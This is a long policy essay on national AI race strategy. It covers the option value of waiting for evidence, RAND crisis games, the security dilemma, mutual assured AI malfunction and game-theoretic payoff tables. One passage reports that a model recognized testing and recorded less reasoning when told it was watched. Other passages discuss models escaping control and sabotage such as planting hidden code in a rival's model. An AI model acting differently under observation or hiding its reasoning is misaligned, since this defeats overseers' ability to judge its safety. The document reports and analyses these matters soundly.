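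None of these models includes competition with a foreign rival, which is the main reason governments give for not slowing down. The speed limit also only works if the government can measure how far the technology has scaled and estimate its benefits and dangers.

### A worked example

Suppose a government must choose between racing to build advanced AI and holding back. Racing is worth 100 if serious danger is far away and −200 if it is near. Restraint is worth 10 either way. The government thinks there is a 0.4 probability that danger is near. If it chooses now, racing has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, so it should choose restraint, which is worth 10.

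Now suppose it can wait for a report that will be right 80 percent of the time. It will race if the report places danger far away and hold back otherwise.

- With probability 0.48, danger is far away and the report is right. Racing then adds 48 to the expected value.
- With probability 0.08, danger is near and the report is wrong. Racing then subtracts 16.
- With probability 0.44, the report places danger near. Restraint then adds 4.4.

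Waiting is worth the total, 36.4. That is 26.4 more than the best choice available today, and this difference is the option value.

But restraint may become impossible while the government waits, perhaps because companies have built too much to stop. The government would then have to race before it sees the report. If the chance of this is *q*, waiting is worth 36.4 − 56.4*q*, which beats immediate restraint only if *q* is below about 0.47. If waiting also reduces the payoff by 10, for example because the government has to pay for preparations, the limit falls to 0.29.

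The limit also depends heavily on the quality of the report.

| Accuracy of the report | Value of waiting if *q* is zero | Highest *q* at which waiting is best | The same, if waiting costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | Waiting gains nothing | Waiting loses |
| 70% | 22.6 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 80% | 36.4 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 50.2 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

A report with 60 percent accuracy is useless here because the government should hold back regardless of the report's findings. A report can change the decision only if its accuracy exceeds about 61 percent.

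The calculation can also produce a deadline. If the government has a 5 percent chance each month of losing the ability to hold back, *q* reaches 0.29 in less than seven months and 0.47 in about 12, so the government should not wait two years for a report, even an excellent one.

The example is much simpler than the real decision. In the example, rivals do not react, the evidence arrives all at once, and the government cannot choose a slow, capped program that might be better than either racing or restraint. The loss of 200 is also far too small if the danger is human extinction. If the loss were 2,000, the report would have to be right about 94 percent of the time to justify racing. A government that does not expect evidence that reliable gains nothing by waiting and should hold back now.

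### Paying too much for open doors

People sometimes give up money to keep options that are worth nothing to them. In "Keeping Doors Open" (2004), Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely had students play a computer game with three doors. Each door led to a room where every click earned a small sum. Players had a fixed number of clicks and used one whenever they changed rooms. The rooms paid the same on average, so there was little reason to keep switching.

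In one version of the game, doors shrank and eventually disappeared if players ignored them. Players of this version switched far more often to keep the doors from vanishing, and they earned less. Ariely later put the loss at about 15 percent. The habit persisted when the researchers charged for switching, when they told players what the rooms paid, and even when players could restore a lost door with a click.

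Danielle Navarro, Peter Tran and Nicole Baz found a similar reluctance to lose options in two experiments published in 2018. People's choices fitted a standard model of learning until neglected options could vanish. The experiments used a different game from the original, so they support the general idea but do not replicate the design. Independent evidence is especially useful here because Ariely co-wrote an unrelated paper that a journal retracted in 2021 over fabricated data. He has denied fabricating the data.

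Ministers are in a different position from students playing for a few cents, and AI strategies differ in value far more than the rooms in the experiments did, so the experiments cannot show that any particular government spending is wasteful. They do give officials a reason to ask what evidence would persuade them to use each option they pay to preserve. For example, a government that would never attack foreign data centers should not pay to keep that option available.

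### What resilience is worth

Jackson compares AI competition to a sprint followed by a marathon. The sprint ends when someone builds a much more capable AI. In the marathon, countries accumulate the benefits of using it, minus the harm from accidents, misuse and unrest. Jackson's four scenarios range from a large net benefit to a large net harm. In the two middle scenarios, a country that gets the technology later can overtake the winner of the sprint if it suffers just 5 percent less harm.

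To see how much that 5 percent would be worth, suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and the winner has a two-year head start.

| Scenario | Winner's yearly costs | Winner's yearly result | Runner-up's yearly result | When the runner-up overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large net benefit | 10 | 90 | 90.5 | After 360 years |
| Small net benefit | 90 | 10 | 14.5 | After about 4.4 years |
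| Small net cost | 102 | −2 | 3.1 | Already ahead when it starts |
| Large net cost | 150 | −50 | −42.5 | Already ahead when it starts |

The runner-up could spend up to 4.5 a year on resilience in the second scenario before the spending canceled out the savings, but only 0.5 in the first. Resilience works like insurance. It is worth most if AI goes badly and may be poor value if AI goes well.

Jackson's argument depends on the runner-up also getting the technology. If the winner gained a decisive strategic advantage and used it to shut other countries out, suffering less harm from accidents would not help those countries. In his worse scenarios, accidents also spread across borders, so a country that stayed out of the sprint could still be harmed.

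Resilience can also strengthen the case for racing. In the worked example, if better preparation cut the near-danger loss from 200 to less than 125, racing would beat restraint even without a report. That would be a good reason to go faster if the preparation worked, but acting on it would be disastrous if officials had overestimated how well they were prepared.

### Signs that danger is near

One sign to watch is the share of AI research that AI does itself, because automated research could make capabilities grow faster than governments can respond. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models.

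METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, independently assessed Anthropic's progress after 11 weeks of access to its data and staff. It concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. It also concluded, with low confidence, that there was no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months.

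METR's estimate could be too high, because the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said they thought their latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these polls very little weight. In the published version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speedup could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a good reason to withhold the details from the public, but not from a few government officials with security clearance.

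Another sign is whether testers can still tell if a model is safe. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that, about half the time, OpenAI's Astra model recognized that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it. Problems like these make future reports less accurate, and in the worked example a drop from 80 to 70 percent accuracy removes much of the value of waiting.

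Officials can also watch whether outside reviewers accept developers' own risk assessments. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey whose size, questions and framing METR criticized. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's newer claim that misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. That reassurance will not last if the pace of capability gains keeps doubling.

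Anthropic's experience also shows how hard it is to use a threshold that people can interpret differently. Its safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. McCandlish replied to METR's findings by promising a company report on where Anthropic stood. Forecasts would not have given much warning either, since the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

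### Whether a lead buys time for caution

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for using a lead in AI to improve safety. He argued that a country well ahead of its rivals has "room to maneuver", because it can give up part of its lead when it needs more time. It might pause for six months at a critical stage, or move much of its compute from building stronger models to making them safe. Two countries in a close race can do neither, because each fears that the other will pull ahead. He also thought a treaty would be too easy to break in such a race.

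The argument depends on the size of the lead. Aschenbrenner wrote that a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety". If The Cipher Brief's estimate of a two-to-three-month lead is right, a six-month pause would leave the United States three or four months behind China, assuming China kept going at the same speed. A Foreign Affairs article also predicts that most breakthroughs will spread rapidly to America's rivals, leaving only a short window to use them. These estimates are rough, partly because American companies have unreleased models that are stronger than the public ones, and Chinese companies may too.

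Even a long national lead might be hard to use for safety work, because several competing companies hold it. After finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking, OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. Rodriguez explains that each week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to win its customers, investors and researchers. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. The government would therefore have to make all the leading companies slow down together to turn the American lead into time for safety work.

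A pause might also set the United States back less than the size of its lead suggests. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, argues in an interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. He thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules.

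Intelligence agencies could test how much Chinese developers rely on American research and releases by checking whether they keep up their pace when American companies publish and release little. The agencies should also track how well American companies protect their models' weights, because a rival that steals the weights can immediately erase even a two-year lead.

### Slowing down early enough to stop later

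Weak security is central to Christiano's argument for slowing down now. He expects development to be hardest to stop once the danger becomes clear, which is when a government might plan to stop it. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz's summary of the podcast, describes Christiano's warning that if a company built a very powerful model and delayed using it for safety reasons, the model would probably leak or someone would steal it. The company would then face a rival that had the same model and took fewer precautions. Mowshowitz writes that a developer in that position would find its freedom of action "dramatically limited".

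Christiano also doubts that developers and governments would notice the danger in time. In terms of the worked example, he thinks *q* is already high and that the way to reduce it is to slow down early and use the time to repair these weaknesses.

He gives roughly a one-in-three chance that developers will build superintelligence within a year if they do not slow down. He puts the risk of losing control of AI during that year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. In the Christiano lectures, he acknowledged that these numbers are personal judgments and that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events can supply them. He told his Toronto audience that there was no evidence that progress would slow on its own within four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

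Part of Christiano's evidence is the surge of AI results in mathematics in October, which he thinks surpassed the previous decade. Computers can check a proof more easily than they can check whether an idea in AI research is good. Christiano grants that AI research is messier than mathematics and more limited by compute, but he expects the enormous investment in automating it to help overcome these obstacles. If he is wrong about the timing, a slowdown would delay useful medicine and science and might give up part of the American lead for little benefit.

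A slowdown also does not improve security by itself, and a longer pause gives thieves more time to copy existing models. Governments would need to tie the slower pace to specific repairs and decide in advance how to tell when developers had finished them. With those conditions, Christiano's proposal preserves option value better than simply waiting, because a government could still stop, or speed up if the danger proves distant.

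### What RAND's crisis games found

RAND has tested how people decide under this kind of pressure by running games in which players act as senior officials. Three of its reports cover 39 games in seven scenarios.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announced that it had reached what it regarded as AGI and asked for government support. Players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some American advantage for an understanding with China. The players also disagreed about how much time they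 had, partly because they defined AGI differently.

A second set of seven two-hour games ran between June 2025 and April 2026. In these Societal Warfare games, described in RAND's *Infinite Potential* report, a Chinese influence campaign exploited Americans' anger about AI and job losses, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. They struggled to establish who was responsible and agree on a response in time for it to be useful.

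RAND ran the other 26 games between June 2025 and February 2026, using five scenarios that included cyberattacks and energy crises. It asked what governments would need to prepare before such an event and which decisions would matter most once it began.

These games cannot predict what a real president would do. RAND's researchers wrote the scenarios, so they partly created the time pressure in the Societal Warfare games. Law students do not have a president's responsibilities, and RAND's own staff may share its assumptions. The reports also summarize discussions instead of comparing groups that received different information. The Two Moonshots result is still useful because players who saw the same crisis chose opposite responses based on what they already believed. Real officials would probably have similar disagreements, and they would have little time to resolve them.

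### Setting the conditions in advance

Officials can settle some of these arguments before a crisis by agreeing on which signs would force a decision and what would happen next. A government could adopt conditions such as those below.

| Sign | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of AI research | Independent evaluators find that AI leads more than half of the research at any major developer | Cap the growth of training runs at all developers and choose a strategy within 60 days |
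| Ability to test models | Testers cannot tell whether a new model is safe | Block its release and the training of a stronger successor until they can |
| Security | A government team manages to steal a frontier model's weights in an exercise | Halt training of stronger models until a repeat attempt fails |
| American lead | Intelligence agencies estimate that it is shorter than the pause that safety work would need | Stop relying on the lead for caution and seek matching limits from rivals |
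| Time | Twelve months pass without a decision | The president chooses on the existing evidence |

Companies might try to avoid triggering the conditions, for example by classifying AI-led research as human work, so evaluators would need access to internal records. A government would also need to obtain the legal power for each action before the relevant condition was met. Otherwise, it might spend the 60 days arguing about its authority while companies continued training.

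Setting the conditions too strictly will cause false alarms. In the worked example, holding back when danger is far away gives up 90, while racing when danger is near loses 210 more than restraint. With those figures, the government should hold back whenever it thinks the probability of near danger is above 30 percent. Officials who think a missed opportunity would be worse, or a disaster less bad, can use their own figures and get a higher threshold. They should write the threshold down before the next warning arrives, because it will be much harder to agree on afterward.

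## How rivals react when a state keeps its options open

Rivals will judge a government by what it is able to do, even if it has written down when it would slow or speed up AI development. They cannot see how it intends to use its data centers, and those intentions may change after the next election. Options that make one government feel safer can therefore alarm another, whose reaction may take some of those options away.

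### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response. The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account in "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978). The dilemma can occur even when nobody wants a war. A country that imports its food may build a navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could blockade its neighbors. If they respond by building ships too, the first country ends up poorer and no safer.

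Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. AI may meet both conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that attackers have a strong advantage in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and a data center looks the same from a satellite whether its operators are designing drugs or searching for flaws in a rival's software.

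Suppose the United States leads China by six months and wants to be able to pause for that long at a critical stage. It builds spare data centers that it could use either for safety work or for a final sprint. China sees the capacity to sprint, puts more money into its own program and cuts the lead to three months. The United States has spent money on the data centers but can no longer pause for six months without falling behind. China has less freedom too, because it feels unable to slow down.

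In a 1976 book, Jervis distinguished rivals that arm out of fear from rivals that arm out of ambition. Firmness may stop an ambitious rival but makes a frightened one more dangerous, while concessions calm the frightened rival and encourage the ambitious one. Defenders of freedom of action can fairly say that China wants advanced AI for its economy and military whatever the United States does. American officials therefore need to know how much of China's effort is a response to their own.

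### How American options look from Beijing

A recent exchange shows that planning for an option can quickly alarm a rival. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, examines how the United States or China might gain or lose power as AGI emerges. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration.

In a scenario where China is about to reach AGI first, Stokes suggests that the United States could sabotage the Chinese systems through infiltration or cyberattack, which he thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Missiles and bombs are his "final option", and he calls them the most dangerous. TechRadar's headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, omits that caution. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* reports that Stokes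 said at an online event that agencies such as the Department of Defense should examine scenarios for disrupting Chinese work. He also wants Washington to assess what intelligence would justify each more aggressive step.

To an American planner, this is ordinary preparation for an option the president may never use. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, treated it as evidence of American aims. The editorial said containment of China had slipped "from a contest over rules into fantasies of force". It pointed to the institute's close ties with the government and warned that Stokes's ideas could become official policy. It also called for open international cooperation on AI.

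The *Global Times* writes partly to influence foreign readers, so its angry tone is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe. Official statements are calmer but make a related complaint. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says all countries have an equal right to develop AI and opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct others. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Both statements present American controls as an attempt to hold China down, and neither mentions any Chinese policy that might have prompted the controls.

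Yuan, who introduced RAND's work to Chinese readers for Fudan University, was more hopeful about cooperation. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr notes that most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual contest, in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. If those reports are accurate, Beijing does not yet expect a sudden defeat.

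American companies also shape Chinese perceptions. Xiao (2025), quoted by Patell and Guest, found that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American state power. Beijing may therefore pay attention to statements such as Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which calls it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic presents this goal as defensive, citing its fear that authoritarian governments will use AI for repression. But it also expects AI to alter the balance of power among nations, which gives Chinese readers reason to worry about American leadership.

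### The case that rivals will sabotage each other

Hendrycks and colleagues expect every major power to consider options like those Stokes lists. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Their argument has five steps.

1. A state that alone had superintelligence might gain complete dominance, for example by locating the submarines that carry its rivals' nuclear missiles.
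2. Its rivals would be in danger either way. If the state controlled the AI, it could dictate to them, and if it lost control, the AI would threaten everyone.
3. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds.
4. They also have the means, because AI projects are easy to spy on and sabotage.
5. Each government expects the others to act this way, so none dares to make an open bid for dominance.

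The fourth step relies on a ladder of increasingly severe attacks. A rival could begin by spying on developers, and a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack might be enough to do this. It could then secretly corrupt a model's training. Training runs often go wrong without interference, so the developer might not realize it had been attacked. The rival could escalate to open cyberattacks on power and cooling systems, and then to physical strikes on data centers and threats against unrelated targets.

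A developer could try to protect its data center from rivals by building it underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that this would work. Construction could take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data center, which would give rivals years to disrupt it. The total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that governments must work to maintain the stalemate it calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). It says they should make clear how they would escalate, build large data centers far from cities, and allow inspections that separate dangerous projects from everyday AI services. They should also agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses in 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Under MAIM,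 every major power gives up the option of building superintelligence alone but can block any other that tries.

### How likely the stalemate is

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American development by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. The chance that all three claims hold is therefore about 25 percent.

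The same figures imply a chance of about 17 percent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. Delaney's numbers are personal judgments, and he treats the three claims as largely independent. Still, anyone who welcomes MAIM as a way to slow AI development should count that risk against it.

The best-known critics are the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, who wrote *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). They doubt that either country could destroy enough of the other's AI sites or trust its own intelligence enough to start a war, and Mazarr repeats these doubts in a later essay. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have answered the critics, and Delaney collects the main replies and adds some of his own.

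The defenders reasonably argue that the threat of sabotage is credible. An attacker does not need to destroy hundreds of sites if it can ruin a few important training runs, and most frontier compute is in a small number of places. China could also plant hidden code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and the US military might hesitate to use the model for anything important. These arguments make limited sabotage believable, but they do not show that sabotage could hold back a determined country for years.

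The critics' argument about thresholds is stronger. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a developer could keep each step too small to justify an attack. Delaney replies that deterrence can work without a clear line. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, yet it is more careful than it would be if NATO countries never did so. A state could also reveal its limits by starting with minor sabotage and leaving time for talks.

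That comparison is less reassuring than it seems, because both sides can see an aircraft cross a border, while the important events in AI happen inside a company's computers. The victim of a small cyberattack might mistake it for ordinary spying or a bug and miss the warning.

Mazarr also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War stalemate. Nuclear deterrence became stable because each side could absorb an attack and still retaliate, so neither had to strike first. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival succeeds, since a rival that reached superintelligence might be able to block any attack. Each government would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough and could easily misread them. Even if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that states will behave this way, governments may do better to prevent the situation than to base their strategy on it.

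### A game with and without shared risk

Game theory can show why two governments might sabotage each other even though both would prefer peace. Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but if both act selfishly, both do worse than if they had cooperated. In Root's version, cooperation between the United States and China produces the most economic growth, yet both choose sabotage. The payoffs below are invented to match this version. The first number in each cell is the American payoff, and the second is the Chinese payoff.

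| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Sabotage is the better choice for the United States whatever China does. The United States gets 4 instead of 3 if China cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if China sabotages. The same is true for China, so the only equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices that neither side would change alone, is mutual sabotage. Each side then gets 1, instead of the 3 it would get if both cooperated.

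Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated rounds is unusual, because players who expect to meet again can often sustain cooperation by threatening to punish cheating. But the threat is weak if one of them might win outright before the next round.

Cooperation becomes possible in Root's last model, which includes shared risks such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI and systems that escape control. In the invented game, suppose that sabotage by either side makes such a disaster more likely and so lowers each country's expected payoff by 2.

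| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **United States sabotages** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

The United States now prefers to cooperate if China does, because a payoff of 3 is better than 2. If China sabotages, the United States still does better by sabotaging in return. Mutual cooperation and mutual sabotage are therefore both equilibria, and the countries reach the first only if each expects the other to cooperate. Any shared loss above 1 has this effect, because a country gains 1 in the original game by sabotaging a cooperative rival.

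But a shared danger does not always lead rivals to cooperate. In *The Suicide Region*, David Tan models why the United States and China are accelerating AI investment while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. In the model, the catastrophe harms both countries whoever causes it, so the risk cancels out when each decides whether to race. The same happens in the invented game if every payoff falls by 2, including the payoffs when both countries cooperate. Every outcome is worse, but sabotage is again the better choice in every case.

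The opposite assumption makes cooperation much easier. If each country that sabotages lowers both sides' payoffs by 2, mutual sabotage lowers them by 4 and leaves each side with −3. A country facing a saboteur would then do better to cooperate and accept −2. Cooperation depends on whether leaders believe that their own restraint reduces the danger. A Chinese official who thinks American companies will build an uncontrollable AI regardless has no reason to hold back, however frightening the prospect.

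### The claim that a race defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the main assumptions of those who want the United States to race, then argues that these assumptions make racing a mistake. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, understand what is at stake and care most about survival.

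If both are true, rivals will see an American project as a threat to their existence and may attack it. The United States could avoid this only if its rivals did not understand the technology, did not know about the project, or still thought they could win. The first possibility contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. The second is unlikely because the project needs enormous data centers. In the third, the race is close and the United States might lose it.

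Katzke and Futerman see two more dangers for a country that gets past this stage. A system that could defeat a superpower's military could also defeat the country that owned it if it escaped control. It would provide a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew too quickly for rivals to catch up, and control is hardest when growth is fast. Even if the country kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have overwhelming power over their fellow citizens, so an American victory could destroy the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

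Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. A forum post titled *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also rejects the prisoner's dilemma, the more common model. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with these payoffs, again with the American figure first.

| | China holds back | China races |
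|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A government facing these payoffs needs little trust in its rival. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. Katzke and Futerman therefore think the two countries could keep an agreement even if inspectors could not catch every violation.

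The conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for a country that races alone. Suppose American leaders valued dominance at 20, thought they had a 60 percent chance of achieving it safely and counted failure as zero. Racing alone would then be worth 12, more than the 10 from mutual restraint, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman exclude such leaders by assuming that states seek survival, not supremacy. That assumption fits the stated position of American advocates of a race, who usually describe their aim as defensive, but rivals may not believe them. Katzke and Futerman cite Amodei's call for democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority" as the kind of statement that gives China and Russia reason to worry.

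Their own example also shows how a cautious government could decide to race. Suppose it thinks its AI has a 10 percent chance of escaping control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control of its own. It will then go ahead unless an agreement brings the chance of China building one below 10 percent.

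The argument is weaker against people who want a lead for other reasons. A country that sought steady economic gains from AI, without expecting a sudden military breakthrough, would give its rivals less cause to attack. Katzke and Futerman accept this and distinguish a race to superintelligence from the pursuit of a general technological advantage. Rivals may find it harder to tell the two apart, because the same companies and data centers serve both.

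### Showing restraint

Patell and Guest propose that the United States promise never to use powerful AI to endanger other nations' survival. This promise would make the United States safer only if its rivals believed it. As a precedent, Patell and Guest note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability, even though this reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

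Rivals have two reasons to doubt a promise the United States makes today. An enormous gain in power could outweigh whatever the country stood to lose by breaking its word. Its intentions could also change, because new leaders took office or because the existing ones found dominance within reach. Patell and Guest compare several ways of making a promise more believable, and each somewhat limits the country's freedom of action.

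| Measure | Freedom the United States gives up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | Very little | Talk is cheap |
| Public pledge to respect other states' sovereignty | Changing its mind without damage to its reputation | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
| Training AI to respect sovereignty | Using its AI for some operations against other states | Users can often get around such training, and developers can undo it |
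| Chips that prevent certain AI capabilities | Some weapons, and perhaps useful research | The technology may need several years, and ordinary research can still lead to weapons |
| Valuable assets held in escrow | Control of those assets until it has kept its promise | The assets must be worth more than dominance |
| Making an attack on others' survival technically impossible | The option itself | Rivals would have to verify every AI system, including secret ones and successors |

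The United States could not reassure China by spending a large sum as a sign of good faith. Suppose that reaching powerful AI without a war is worth 30 to a restrained American government and 100 to an aggressive one. The restrained government would pay up to 30 to reassure China, but the aggressive one would pay just as much and attack later, so China could not tell from the payment which government it faced.

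Escrow is more promising because only a government that breaks its promise loses the money. If an aggressive government would gain 70 by using its advantage against others, a deposit worth 80 would make this unprofitable. In practice, nobody can calculate what world domination is worth, and the deposit would have to be held by someone whom even a dominant United States could not coerce.

Training AI to respect sovereignty would be the easiest of the stronger measures to start. The United States has already accepted the principle in the UN Charter and in its 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China, so developers could write it into the documents that define how their models should behave. But Washington would then have to ask for a kind of refusal that it has been trying to keep out of military systems, as in the Anthropic case.

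### Riding out the transition

Under the AGI Rideout strategy, the United States would give up much less. Frelinger and Mueller propose making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing defenses against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They do not propose trying to win the race or slow it. In a September RAND podcast (2026), Mueller compared the transition to "shooting the rapids", where surviving the trip is a large part of the aim and nobody fully controls the boat.

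The name comes from nuclear strategy. A country that could ride out a nuclear attack did not have to respond the moment it saw a missile. In the 1950s, both superpowers feared a surprise attack that would destroy their forces. By the late 1960s, enough weapons would have survived on each side to make such an attack pointless, so leaders had more time and choices in a crisis. Frelinger said that "time is an asset" under this approach. The superpowers' experience is the clearest case of two rivals gaining freedom of action together, because each became safer as the other grew less afraid.

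Whether resilience would have the same effect in AI depends on what a government protects. Emergency plans for hospitals and power grids threaten nobody, but a hardened data center protects a project that rivals may want to be able to stop. Under MAIM, fortification looks like preparation for a bid for dominance and could provoke an early attack. Delaney suggests that people who favor MAIM should not want the highest level of cybersecurity, since rivals who can see inside a project have less need to bomb it. Weaker security would also expose frontier models to theft by criminals and terrorists, which is a serious risk to accept for the sake of transparency.

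Mueller also thinks the government has only limited ability to influence the technology's progress. This may be too pessimistic, because Washington has already used export controls to force a company to disable two models. If the government could slow development, a strategy that left this out would omit one of its more valuable options.

Under Resilient Equilibrium, Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would also improve its intelligence, keep up in AI development and prepare society for accidents and attacks. The promise addresses the fear that hardening alone might create. However, Mazarr also recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the AI system, which would make it harder for China to check whether the United States was keeping its promise.

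### Belief in a decisive advantage

Both remedies weaken as a rival grows more certain that superintelligence will bring a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose Chinese leaders would risk war if they saw more than a 15 percent chance that the United States would use AI to destroy China's independence. Suppose they also see a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and an 80 percent chance that the United States would then use it against China. The combined chance is 20 percent, so they would risk war.

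Chinese leaders would not need to be fully convinced of American restraint for this to change. If they lowered their last estimate from 80 percent to just under 60, the total would fall below 15 percent. But if they were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, they would have to put the chance of its using that advantage below 15 percent to get the same result. Patell and Guest accept that their measures would probably fail against a rival that was sure the United States would succeed and be hostile. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and write that states "cannot trust" rivals not to use superintelligence against them.

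Resilience has a similar limit. If a Chinese government expected an American AI to disable its nuclear missiles, better protection for American data centers would take away one of its last ways to prevent that, rather than reassure it. Rideout could calm such a government only if China's own ability to retaliate remained secure.

Delaney points out that a country can keep its nuclear command systems disconnected from outside networks, and that even a very successful attack might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, with no single moment when one country could dominate the others. If Chinese leaders agree with both assessments, they have little reason to risk a war.

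A gradual lead could still become permanent. RAND researchers use the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that keeps growing because a country reinvests what it earns from AI in better AI. A rival that feared this would see no obvious moment to act, but it might act before the gap became too wide.

The United States can influence these beliefs through what it builds and says. Programs to track Chinese missile submarines with AI, or official talk of permanent superiority, would make a decisive advantage seem possible and intended. Avoiding them would mean giving up some military options, but it would make American promises easier to believe and American resilience less alarming. If China still became convinced that such an advantage was possible and intended, the United States would have to limit the AI program itself and let China verify the limits.

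## When accepting arms control costs or gains freedom of action

A state that accepts limits on its weapons gives up some of its own options, usually because a rival gives up some too. It gains freedom of action if it can then do more of the things it cares about. Ikenberry made a similar argument about a leading state and its allies, but this test also applies to enemies.

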